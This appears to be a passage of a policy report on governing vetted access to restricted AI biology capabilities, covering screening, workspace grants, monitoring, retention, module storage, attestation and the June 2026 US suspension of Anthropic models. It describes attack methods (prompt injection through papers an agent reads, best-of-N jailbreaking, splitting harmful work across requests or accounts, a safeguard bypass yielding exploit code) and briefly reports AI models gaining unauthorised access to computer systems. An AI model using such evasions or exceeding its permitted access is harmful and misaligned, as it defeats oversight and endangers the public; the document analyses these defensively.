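Stricter checks keep out more dishonest laboratories but also more honest ones, and honest applicants probably far outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose 1,000 laboratories apply and five are dishonest. A reviewer who refuses four of the five and 4% of the honest applicants turns away about 40 honest laboratories and approves one dishonest one. If refusing the fifth dishonest laboratory meant refusing 20% of the honest applicants, 199 honest laboratories would be turned away.

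These figures are invented, but they show why a refusal is poor evidence of bad intent. In the first case, about ten of every eleven refused laboratories are honest. Feldman and colleagues want developers to share a list of users who have lost access through misuse, which could stop a banned user from moving to another developer. Adding every refused applicant to that list would mostly punish honest laboratories, and every developer could shut out a small company because one hurried reviewer had refused it.

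## Running the access day to day and withdrawing it

The nine-person diagnostic company now has approval for three named people and a narrow profile, but someone still has to turn the access on. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes the steps for its verification programmes. Anthropic issues a "grant" to the organisation, and an administrator there attaches it to a workspace, which is a section of the organisation's account with its own members. Some programmes do not work in the default workspace, so the director would create a new one and add only the three approved users.

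### What the service checks on each request

When a scientist asks why a test missed a strain, her software sends the question with a credential, usually a token, which is a string of characters the service issued when she logged in. The service applies the grant only if the token belongs to a workspace that has the grant and meets the programme's requirements. An expired login or a request for a restricted model from the wrong workspace produces an error.

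A scientist can easily lose the access by accident. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a customer of the cybersecurity programme, states that the approval covers one organisation's ID number and does not carry over to a personal workspace. Anthropic also warns approved users that legitimate work may still be blocked. It asks them to check the ID, make sure the activity is not a prohibited use, and then report the block through a form for staff to review. The diagnostic company would need a similar way to request a review when the biology classifier wrongly blocks a sequence comparison.

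The token identifies the account but not the person using it. If the three approved users share a login, anyone with the password has access, even though the developer verified only those three people. Someone who leaves the company can keep using the password. The developer also cannot tell the freelancer's questions from the director's, and a thief's requests are hard to pick out from those of three people with different habits. A key pasted into a script that the whole office runs has the same effect.

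Seat limits can tempt people to share logins. Some of Anthropic's programmes cap the number of seats, and if an organisation exceeds the cap, its assigned workspaces lose access until it is back under. A scientist who has an urgent question but no seat might therefore borrow a colleague's login. Replacing a named user should be quick, so that people have less reason to share.

### When an agent does the asking

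An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as databases and programs. *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's research product, Claude Science, has a coordinating agent that starts specialist agents for separate parts of a job. Another agent checks citations and calculations. One instruction from a scientist can therefore lead to hundreds of requests that she never sees.

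Claude Science logs in with OAuth tokens, which let an application act for a user without holding the user's password. Anthropic intends these tokens for subscribers. Its Console also accepts tokens that identify a program instead of a person, for use in automated workloads. With either kind, the developer needs a record of who started the agent. Without one, the developer can't tell which person used it, as with a shared account.

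The simplest arrangement gives an agent every permission its user has. This is convenient, but it conflicts with the principle of least privilege, which limits each agent to the permissions its task requires. An agent that checks citations, for example, does not need the model's advanced virology capabilities. It would be safer to give each agent an access token that covers only its task and expires when the task ends.

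An agent can also pass restricted help to someone the developer never approved. If the company builds a chatbot to answer hospitals' questions about its tests and connects it to the approved workspace, every visitor could use the company's access. An attacker might also hide instructions in a paper that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an outside test of such attacks, but a good score does not make the workspace safe to expose to the public.

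Agents also make monitoring harder. A program that compares 400 variants of a viral sequence sends 400 nearly identical requests, which is also how some attackers search for a jailbreak. If the company tells the developer about large automated jobs in advance, a reviewer can compare the traffic with what the company described.

### The laboratory's continuing duties

The promises an organisation makes on OpenAI's application form, including the insider-risk controls, apply for as long as it uses the programme. In a nine-person company, the person named to oversee the access is probably the director, who is also one of the users. The outside adviser who checks the list of users should therefore also review her account.

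The customer must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, any misuse or compromise of the access, and any violation of the terms. Suspicion alone triggers the duty to report unauthorised access. If the freelancer loses his laptop on Friday evening and the director suspects that someone could use it to get in, she has until Saturday evening to report it, even if she doesn't yet know whether anyone has. She should disable his account before writing the report, and she should know in advance where to send it.

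She must also tell OpenAI in writing when anything in the application changes materially, such as the freelancer's departure or a new use for the model. Failing to do so is a material breach. OpenAI can change the terms by posting a new version, which a customer accepts by continuing to use the programme, so someone at the company has to reread the terms from time to time.

OpenAI can suspend or end the access at its sole discretion and without a refund, and it can add conditions. This discretion is reasonable because a developer that suspects an account has been stolen cannot wait for lawyers to discuss the evidence. But the biology terms contain no appeal and no deadline for reviewing a suspension, so a false alarm could stop a customer's work in the middle of an outbreak. An immediate suspension followed by a human review within a day or two would protect the public just as well and harm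 honest laboratories much less.

Developers can also limit access without withdrawing it entirely. In its approval email, Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or revoke the adjusted safeguards if a customer's activity falls outside the approved uses. If the diagnostic company started asking about growing viruses, the developer could switch off mutation prediction and ask for an explanation, while leaving sequence comparison on.

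### What thirty days of records can show

A developer has to keep records to enforce any of this. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect on 9 June 2026, the company keeps prompts to Mythos-class models and the models' answers for 30 days. It does so even for business customers whose agreements otherwise provide for zero data retention (storing nothing). Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, gives 30 days as the minimum.

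Some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Each might look like an ordinary failed question if the system examined it alone and then discarded it. Someone can hide a harmful project in the same way, by dividing it into innocent-looking parts or spreading it over several accounts.

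The diagnostic company may have its own worries about storage, because its prompts could contain unpublished sequences, a hospital's confidential results or product details that would interest a competitor. By default, no Anthropic employee can read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in controlled circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless it has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

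These protections are reasonable, but they may not satisfy a hospital whose patients never agreed to let an AI company hold their data. The hospital can reduce the problem by removing patient details and using the approved workspace only for work that needs it, since its other workspaces can keep zero retention. For now, Anthropic lets eligible cybersecurity customers who already have zero retention keep it for Mythos 5.2. It has not announced the same exception for its life-science programme, so a biology laboratory should expect Anthropic to store its conversations.

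The 30-day window is also short for biology, where a project can take months. An attacker who asked one sensitive question every five weeks would never have two in the same window. If none of the questions triggered a flag, Anthropic would have no earlier conversation to compare with the latest one. Longer storage would help catch such an attacker but would expose every honest laboratory's work for longer. One compromise would be to keep a brief record of the topic and date of each restricted answer after deleting the text.

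### Monitoring data that the customer keeps

*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes another arrangement, which Anthropic developed with more than 100 customers and plans to offer. The customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Anthropic planned to begin the rollout in autumn 2026, and in late November its page for Mythos 5.2 still listed the system as not yet available.

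This suits a large bank, which has a security department and mainly wants to know if someone has stolen an employee's login, but it works less well for a small biology laboratory. In a nine-person company, the person who receives the flag may be the person who caused it, and in a front company, the attackers would receive the flag and learn to be more careful. The developer would also need some assurance that the customer could not delete the data before the automated system examined it.

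OpenAI is testing a different design, Private Safety Processing, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It also looks for misuse across related interactions, but it sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the prompts or answers behind it. The data can stay on the customer's infrastructure or with OpenAI under keys the customer controls.

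For restricted biology, the warning should reach the developer as well as the laboratory, which favours OpenAI's design. A developer that receives a warning without the text of the conversation has to either suspend the laboratory on very little evidence or ask it for the text, and a dishonest laboratory could refuse or stall. The contract for a biology configuration should require the laboratory to show a flagged conversation to an agreed reviewer within a fixed time, or lose access.

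### Where to keep a removable module

With removable modules such as GRAM's, the developer also has to decide where to store the virology module. Setting the module's switch to 0 for a public request leaves its weights on the server, and anyone who controls the server can set the switch back to 1. The developer can instead delete the module from the public's copy of the model, so that nobody can turn it on there.

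| Where the virology module is | If the service wrongly approves a public user | If a thief copies a public server's weights |
|---|---|---|
| On every server, switched off for public requests | The user gets the module's help | The thief gets the module |
| Only on servers for vetted users | The user gets it only if the service also sends the request to those servers | The thief gets the public model |
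| On the laboratory's own computers | The public service has no module to offer | The thief gets the public model, but could steal the module from the laboratory |

Keeping the module on every server is cheaper because all customers can share the same machines, while separate servers for vetted laboratories would sit idle whenever none of them was working. A developer could instead load the module only when an approved laboratory starts a session and clear it from memory afterwards, though this would add a short delay. For virology, the extra expense or delay seems justified, since the main reason to build a removable module is to keep it out of the public's copy of the model.

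Deleting the module from one copy of the model leaves it in the original, the backups and any versions saved during training. At two bytes per weight, a module from the 800-million-parameter GRAM model takes up roughly 98 megabytes, so it would fit easily on a memory stick. It is of little use without the matching core, but every public server has the core. The developer should therefore encrypt the stored module, record each time someone loads it, and require two people to approve any new copy.

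### Proving which configuration answered

A laboratory may want to check which capabilities are switched on. A faulty setting could give it the public configuration when it is paying for vetted access, or it may want evidence for an auditor that other dangerous capabilities are off. Anthropic shows administrators whether a grant is active and whether a workspace has failed a requirement. This helps them find mistakes, but it is still the developer's own account of its service.

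The laboratory can collect some evidence itself. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, advises researchers to record the exact model identifier, the time and any fallback to a weaker model, and to repeat analyses that matter. The laboratory could also keep a few dozen harmless questions that the public configuration usually passes to a weaker model, and run them each week. If fallback messages return, its configuration has probably changed.

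Showing that a capability is off takes many more tests than showing that it is on. Suppose a fault sends 1% of public requests to the configuration with virology enabled. An auditor who sends 100 test requests has a 37% chance of missing the fault, because $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. With 300 requests, the chance falls to about 5%. This assumes that the fault affects requests at random and that the developer does not treat the auditor's account differently.

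Computer security offers stronger proof. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one weight in a model's file changes its hash. An auditor could test a copy of the public model, record its hash, and later check whether the servers are running the same file. But a dishonest operator could have the servers return the right hash whatever they were running, so the auditor also needs remote attestation, in which a chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that its manufacturer can vouch for. Processors that can do this are already on sale.

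Attestation would suit a filtered model or a deleted module, because the public's weights differ from the laboratory's. It would be harder to use with today's commercial switch, because both configurations share the same weights and a hash of them would be identical. The signed measurement would have to include the classifiers and permission settings, which change often. Attestation would also have to show that a particular request went to the measured machine, for example by encrypting the request so that only that machine could read it.

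Even a perfect attestation would show only that the running system is the one the auditor tested. It would not reveal any virology knowledge in the public model that the auditor's tests had missed. Neither Anthropic's instructions for administrators nor OpenAI's biology terms promise customers an attestation, so a laboratory that needs one should ask for it in the contract.

### Break-ins and accidents

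Anthropic reports that some attempted misuse of AI models has already involved stolen or misappropriated credentials belonging to business customers. Tom's Guide described another case, in which a researcher in a region where Anthropic does not offer Claude reached it through US-based virtual infrastructure and an automatically generated account. These cases concern misuse in general, so they do not show how often anyone has abused a vetted laboratory's access.

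Models have also caused accidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's chief executive cited the attack when he called for slower development. These intrusions were not biological accidents, but they matter to a laboratory that lets agents work unattended. The laboratory should log what an agent does with its tools as well as what it writes, and should give it access only to the systems its task needs.

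### Ending the access

Access can end even when nobody has done anything wrong. US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable to customers, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after the government approved. The diagnostic company should therefore keep a way to repair its tests that does not depend on a single model, even if that way is much slower.

When the project finishes, the director should remove the grant from the workspace, cancel the tokens and stop any scheduled agents. A forgotten script with a working key is an easy target because nobody is watching it. In an emergency, the developer can withdraw the grant from its own side. The withdrawal takes effect immediately only if the service checks the grant on every request. If it checks only at login, an agent that started on Monday could still be using the restricted configuration on Wednesday.

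After the developer withdraws access, the laboratory cannot get new answers, but it still has its saved files, and its staff remember what they learned. A contract can require the laboratory to delete the files, but the developer has no practical way to confirm that every copy is gone. If the laboratory had downloaded a virology module, it could keep using the module for as long as it had the matching core model.

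Someone can also use the answers to train another model, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that distillers often work on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and that others could then release the copied capabilities without adequate safeguards. The new model still works after the accounts are closed. A vetted laboratory's login would be especially valuable to a distiller because it gives answers that fake public accounts cannot get. An unexpected rise in the restricted answers an account receives is therefore a reason to pause it while someone calls the laboratory.

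After withdrawing access, the developer has to find out what the user obtained, which can be difficult because unflagged conversations are automatically deleted after 30 days. If it discovers the misuse on day 45, the unflagged conversations from the first two weeks are already gone. It should preserve the remaining records immediately so that no more are deleted.

A watermark may help identify a leaked document. Anthropic adds one to text from models released after 2 August 2026, and eligible regulators and law-enforcement bodies can apply to use its detector. The watermark indicates how likely it is that Claude helped write the text, but it contains no information about the user or organisation, so it cannot show which laboratory leaked a protocol. A person who wrote down the method in their own words would leave no watermark.

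If the user has obtained a dangerous method from the model, the developer can still try to stop them from carrying it out. It could tell the laboratory's biosafety officer which materials the method requires, ask DNA suppliers to watch for particular sequences, and inform the authorities, who can search a building. The developer needs to have these contacts before anything goes wrong, and a contract that allows it to share the laboratory's data with them.

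## Who decides who may turn a capability on

Developers have made most of the decisions described so far, but a government can overrule them. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic disabled all access to both late that evening.

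Control over a restricted configuration consists of the powers to define capability profiles, approve users, switch capabilities on or off, and review disputed decisions. These powers require different skills. A biologist can judge whether a diagnostic laboratory needs help with growing viruses, but an engineer has to make the service apply that judgement to every request. Review is most useful when the reviewer did not make the original decision and has no reason to defend it. One organisation can hold all four powers, as Anthropic largely did for its own models until that Friday in June.

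### The export controls of June 2026

Export controls limit which goods and technologies may leave a country. Under US rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a deemed export. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

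The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including US citizens, whom the government had not told it to cut off. It left its other models running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal controls on users' nationality.

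Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It later traced the concern to a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. At least one other company also warned the government, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

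Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the suspension did not stop anyone from getting the capability Amazon had reported.

The government may also have acted partly because it feared that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Techyes' *Anthropic fable mythos ban ai shutdown* (2026) attributes this account to Semafor, and the government has not confirmed it. If it is true, Anthropic's tests address only part of the government's case, because they do not show whether an unauthorised group had reached the less restricted model.

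Access came back in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Semafor counted more than 100 of them, including government agencies (cited in Engadget, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). Earlier that month, about 200 firms had been using Mythos.

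On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that exports of the models, including deemed exports, no longer needed a licence. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. It at first restored Mythos 5 only to the approved US organisations, and said it was coordinating with the government to add other partners in the US and abroad.

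The configuration with fewer safeguards returned before the one built for the public. That makes sense if the government cared most about who was using the model, because it could check a list of a hundred organisations but not Fable's users.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it flags harmless coding and debugging more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

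Nearly all the technical detail here comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to present the finding as minor. Wingrove and Metz could not establish what the company had to do to satisfy the government. The public therefore knows what the government decided but has mostly Anthropic's evidence, which is too little to judge whether the order was justified.

The scope of the order matters more to a biosecurity laboratory than the merits of Amazon's finding. The reported concern was about cybersecurity, but the government restricted whole models, so a biologist who used Fable 5 to analyse data also lost access. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, a US laboratory would have kept its access, except for its foreign postdoctoral researchers, even those who had been carefully vetted.

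### The government's part in biology access

The US government is also Anthropic's partner in the Life Sciences Verification Program. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, it limited the model to a set of US organisations and again said it was coordinating with the government to expand access to domestic and international partners.

The Commerce Department had stopped requiring a licence for the previous models more than two months earlier. The government evidently kept some influence over who gets access without a formal order, though Anthropic may also have wanted to start with laboratories that US officials could help it check. Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 does not mention a limit to US organisations, so a foreign laboratory should ask whether it is eligible before preparing an application.

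Anthropic does not explain in these announcements what the partnership involves. Officials might approve each laboratory, check names against security records, or only comment on the rules. The difference matters to applicants because a laboratory could complain to Anthropic if the company refused it, but might never learn the reason if the refusal was based on a government record.

| Power | The developer's part | The US government's part |
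|---|---|---|
| Drawing the profiles | Anthropic and OpenAI write their own rules | Worked with Anthropic on the cybersecurity classifier added in June |
| Approving users | Both companies decide on applications | Approved the organisations that regained Mythos 5 in June, and is a partner in Anthropic's biology programme |
| Operating the switch | Both companies run the service, and a customer's administrator assigns the access | Forced Anthropic to suspend two models |
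| Reviewing decisions | Company staff look at complaints | CAISI tested Anthropic's safeguards |

The last row is the weakest because CAISI's tests concern how well the safeguards work and do nothing for a laboratory that a developer has wrongly refused. Outside testing has also narrowed in one respect. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute did not get to test Anthropic's September model before release, although it had previously worked with unreleased versions and early safeguards. The institute can still find faults after release, when the public is already using the model.

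### The case for the developer

The developer knows the model best and can correct a profile within weeks and cut off a stolen account in minutes. Any arrangement that took control of access away from the developer would have to replace this knowledge and speed.

A developer that decides who may use a capability has a conflict of interest if it also has a business in biology. According to *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area and announced in June that it intended to run drug programmes. It reportedly bought a biotechnology start-up for about $400 million in stock, and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis sits on its board. A small company that applied for access to work on a new treatment would have to describe its plans to a possible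 competitor, which would then decide whether the company could use the best available tool.

Anthropic can answer part of this. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery, and the company's head of life sciences said it would do preclinical work in areas that traditional companies find financially unattractive. Anthropic could also separate the staff who read applications from those who plan drug programmes, as banks separate advisers from traders. But applicants could not check this separation themselves, so the company would need an outside auditor to make it credible.

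Some scientists doubt that AI companies know enough biology to define the profiles. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist published by Cremieux, accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk with little public evidence of competence in biology. It cites the breadth of Fable 5's original safeguards as an example, though the August update weakened that complaint. The post also contains a warning that still applies. If legislators had copied Fable 5's June profile into law, every developer would have had to block school biology, and the correction, which took Anthropic several weeks, would have required amending the law.

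### The case for a government

A government has access to security records, so it may know whether an applicant is a security risk, while a company that refuses an application on those grounds is guessing. A government can also apply one rule to every developer in its territory, and it answers to voters, who would suffer in a pandemic.

The June episode is the best argument against giving a government this power without conditions. Officials acted within a day, published little evidence, and used nationality as a substitute for risk. They also stopped much harmless work to deal with a narrow problem. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new frontier model releases, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

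OpenAI came under similar pressure. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners at the administration's request, but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Gold also saw the dispute as a sign that AI lacks a consistent regulatory framework.

These objections concern how the government acted more than whether it should have the power. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Such a statute could require officials to give written reasons, limit an order to the dangerous capability, and make the order lapse after a few weeks unless officials produced evidence. The anonymous biologist expects no such restraint and thinks a company that invites regulation cannot control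 what it gets. The events of June fit both views, because the government overreached, by Anthropic's account, but then reversed itself in under three weeks.

Officials also need a threshold for acting. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on its four measures of how serious a jailbreak is. The first measure is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do. Amazon's finding would score low on it because weaker models produced the same result. That is a sensible test, but developers may well write a scale that favours keeping their models on sale.

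The scale would also need changes for biology. It gives a lower score to jailbreaks that work for only a few kinds of task. That is reasonable in cybersecurity, where an attacker usually needs several techniques, but in biology one protocol can be enough, so a narrow jailbreak could be as serious as a broad one.

### The case for an independent body

An independent body would have no commercial or military interest in who gets access. It could apply the same criteria to applicants at every company and hear appeals against both developers and governments. A laboratory would also have less reason to fear that its research plans would reach a competitor.

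A new body, however, would have to invent its own standards, because Carter and Olsen state in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that there are no established best practices for biosecurity in biological AI tools. It would also depend on developers for information about models that change every few months. Its funders could influence it, and without legal powers it could also be ignored. The UK institute, despite its expertise, was not included in the testing before the September release.

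A legislature could deal with the last problem by giving the body a right of access. It could deal with the others by starting the body on work that does not require deep knowledge of each model, such as verifying institutions and reviewing refusals. The body would not need to know how a classifier works to notice that a developer had refused a hospital laboratory for having no publications.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested another way to combine the parties, in which a government could block a model if a third party's assessment showed unacceptable risk. The anonymous biologist quotes the essay in which he proposed this. If access for laboratories worked the same way, a minister would decide after a third party had assessed the risk. The minister could be stricter or more lenient than the assessor, but a refusal that contradicted the recorded assessment would be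 hard to defend.

### Appeal after a refusal

A refused laboratory today mostly has to appeal to the company that refused it. Anthropic's *Identity verification* describes an outside firm, Persona, that holds applicants' identity documents, but Anthropic looks at the records when someone appeals. Anthropic's research credits scheme, which is separate from restricted access, includes a biosecurity assessment, and its rules make all judging decisions "final and binding". OpenAI can suspend a biology customer at its sole discretion.

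Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that running into a block does not by itself mean that a user has broken the rules. This gives honest users some protection, and a developer could apply the same principle when it refuses an application for access.

A meaningful appeal against a refusal needs a new reviewer, a deadline and reasons for the decision. Giving reasons is difficult because telling a front company exactly why it failed would help it prepare a better application. The developer could tell the applicant which kind of evidence was missing and give the full reasons only to an outside panel bound by confidentiality. If the refusal was based on a government record, at least one panel member would need clearance to read it.

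Appeals can also let the wrong people in. In the invented example given earlier, a reviewer turned away 40 honest laboratories and four dishonest ones, and approved one dishonest one by mistake. Suppose all 44 appeal, and the panel admits 20 of the honest laboratories and one of the dishonest ones. The number of dishonest laboratories with access then rises from one to two. Admitting the 20 honest laboratories is probably worth the added risk if the profile includes only sequence comparison, but probably not if it includes help with making a virus spread more easily, so the panel should demand more new evidence for the more dangerous categories.

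If a developer refused access to the nine-person diagnostic company during an outbreak, a fair hearing three months later would be of little use to the hospital. The developer could allow sequence comparison during the appeal and withhold only mutation prediction.

The government addressed the June order to Anthropic, not to the customers who lost access, so a laboratory would have had to wait while the company negotiated on everyone's behalf. A statute could let affected users apply for an exemption, and could automatically exempt public-health laboratories for the first few days of such an order.

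### Laboratories in poorer countries

Outbreaks often begin far from the laboratories that can most easily pass a US company's checks. CEPI, the vaccine funder, is planning an AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, to speed up work ranging from tracking pathogens to designing vaccines and submitting them to regulators. Its users would include researchers, health officials and manufacturers around the world, with stricter checks for riskier tools. Carter and Olsen, who work on the platform for CEPI, say the main challenge is making sure responsible users anywhere can reach what they need. They call for clear, objective criteria, defined in advance, for every level of access.

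CEPI and the World Health Organization's Regional Office for Africa held a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. Participants wanted decisions about who counts as a trusted user or a legitimate institution to depend on context. They also wanted representative, transparent bodies to oversee those decisions.

Objective criteria and attention to context can conflict. A rule that every applicant must have an institutional biosafety committee is clear, but it can exclude public laboratories in countries where few institutions have one. If reviewers may waive the rule whenever the context seems to justify it, applicants can no longer predict the result. A developer could avoid much of this conflict by asking every applicant the same questions and accepting different kinds of evidence. For instance, every laboratory would have to show that someone outside it reviews its hazardous work. A US university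 could send its committee's approval, and a laboratory elsewhere could send a letter from its health ministry or a regional disease-control agency.

If the criteria are set in advance, users can also be approved in advance. A national laboratory could pass the checks before an outbreak and have its access switched on when one started, instead of applying during the emergency.

None of this would help if the developer's government excluded foreigners. Before the June order, Anthropic had announced that it would expand Project Glasswing, its scheme for cyber defenders, to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, but the approval of 26 June covered only US organisations. According to Techyes, the shutdown strengthened foreign politicians and companies' long-standing argument that other countries should not rely on the United States for critical technology. A health ministry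 could reasonably conclude that it needs a second supplier, or a model it can run itself, even if that model is weaker and has fewer safeguards.

### What a refused laboratory can do instead

No single developer can cut a laboratory off from all AI help. A laboratory refused by Anthropic can apply to OpenAI, which requires different evidence, or download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, without anyone's approval. A developer's power as a gatekeeper therefore depends on how much more useful the configuration it reserves for vetted users is than the best alternative available to a user it refuses.

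The June tests found no difference on one narrow cybersecurity task, but that result can't be extended to virology. A developer that wants to justify its biology restrictions should run the same comparison by testing the best publicly available models on the biology tasks it reserves for vetted users. If an open model does as well on a task, the restriction burdens honest laboratories and hardly delays anyone else.

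Where a difference remains, a refused laboratory gets worse answers whether it is honest or not. That is the purpose of refusing a dishonest laboratory, but the laboratory then works on its own computers, where no developer can monitor it. In borderline cases, a narrow profile with close monitoring may be safer than a refusal.

Applicants will learn which developer is the most lenient, and a company that wants more customers in biology could attract them by asking fewer questions. Shared minimum criteria would limit this without requiring every company to make the same decision about each applicant.

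### State customers who want fewer limits

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it. Wingrove and Metz report that Anthropic had sought extra guardrails on military use of its models, and that the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk in March after contract talks broke down. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic sued and a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive.

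Within about three months, one part of the US government punished Anthropic in a dispute over limits on its models, and another suspended two models because their safeguards seemed too weak. These positions are compatible if officials want strict limits for the public and few for the state. Wingrove and Metz describe the disputes as parts of a wider feud but do not report that either caused the other. Even so, a company that needs a government's permission to release its models will find it harder to refuse that government as a customer.

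Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Releases Guardrail-Free Mythos 5 to Security Researchers* states that Anthropic deployed Mythos models inside the National Security Agency for operational cybersecurity work. Government use could raise harder questions in biology. A biodefence agency might ask for help making a pathogen more transmissible, on the grounds that it has to know what an enemy could build. Its staff might well pass every check in this field, because the checks establish competence and affiliation, and staff at a state laboratory have both.

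A developer can decide which capabilities stay closed to everyone, including governments, before any customer asks for them. Preparing a pathogen as a weapon is the clearest example, because the Biological Weapons Convention forbids its member states to develop biological weapons. An exception for defensive research should require approval from outside the agency that wants it and a record that a court or parliamentary committee can inspect.

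### The only holder of the full configuration

Restricting a capability reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but it also gives those who still have access an advantage over everyone else. In biology, that advantage already looks considerable. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins for 12 targets, and nearly 50% of the proteins attached to their targets in tests that two outside organisations validated in the laboratory. Anthropic says the typical rate is 10–15%. A drug company with access would have to make and test far fewer candidates than a rival without it.

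Such a lead may be short, since Opus 5.5 without safeguards later overtook Mythos 5.1 at protein design. But Anthropic trains the models, so it always has the next one first. It can use a new model in its own laboratory without applying to anyone, and the verification checks and conditions for outside customers do not automatically apply to its staff.

If only one organisation can use the full configuration, it can do research that nobody else can repeat or check, and can decide who gets a defence against a new disease first. An insider could also misuse the configuration with little chance that an outsider would notice. These concerns apply equally to a government that approves only its own agencies and to an independent body with sole access.

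One remedy is to apply the profiles to everyone, including the developer. An Anthropic biologist would then need an approved project to use advanced virology, and an outside auditor would see the log. Another is to divide control of the switch. If a developer kept virology in a removable module, it could encrypt the module and split the key with an independent body, so that neither could load the module alone. Control of the commercial switch is harder to divide, because anyone who controls the servers can run the model without its classifiers. Splitting the key would also slow down access in an emergency, and it would not help if there were a full copy of the model elsewhere in the company.

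### What the law covers

Export control law is the one legal power that a government is known to have used against a restricted configuration. It works quickly and covers foreign users both inside the country and abroad. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the chance that a technology ends up with someone other than its approved recipient. A vetted laboratory's login carries that risk. But rules built around borders and nationality are a poor way to decide whether a virologist has a good reason to ask about viral surface proteins.

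President Trump's executive order of 2 June, on AI innovation and security, set up a clearinghouse in which agencies handle cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has agreed to take part. The company's other promises to the government are voluntary, and it wants legislators to make them equally binding on all frontier developers.

Claude's recent text carries a watermark because of the EU AI Act and its code of practice on AI-generated content, and the watermarking duty applies whoever the user is. The Act contains many other duties, and US states have passed their own AI laws, so a developer should get legal advice in each place it operates on whether lifting safeguards for one customer changes its obligations.

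The US rules on select agents and biosafety committees regulate laboratories, whichever AI model they use, and a model's favorable assessment of a plan doesn't replace the committee's approval. But these rules barely apply to a laboratory like the nine-person company, which could still misuse a model's answers.

### Choices for a rule-maker

A legislator who wanted to give access a firmer legal basis would face the choices below, each of which has arguments on both sides.

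| Choice | What speaks for the first option | What speaks for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict whole models, or single capabilities | Officials can issue the order quickly and check it easily | Unrelated work can continue |
| Let a government approve each user, or let it set criteria for others to apply | It can use secret records | Decisions are faster, and officials have less chance to play favourites |
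| Judge users by nationality, or by their institution and project | Nationality is simple to define and fits existing export law | The test follows the actual risk and keeps foreign public-health laboratories in |
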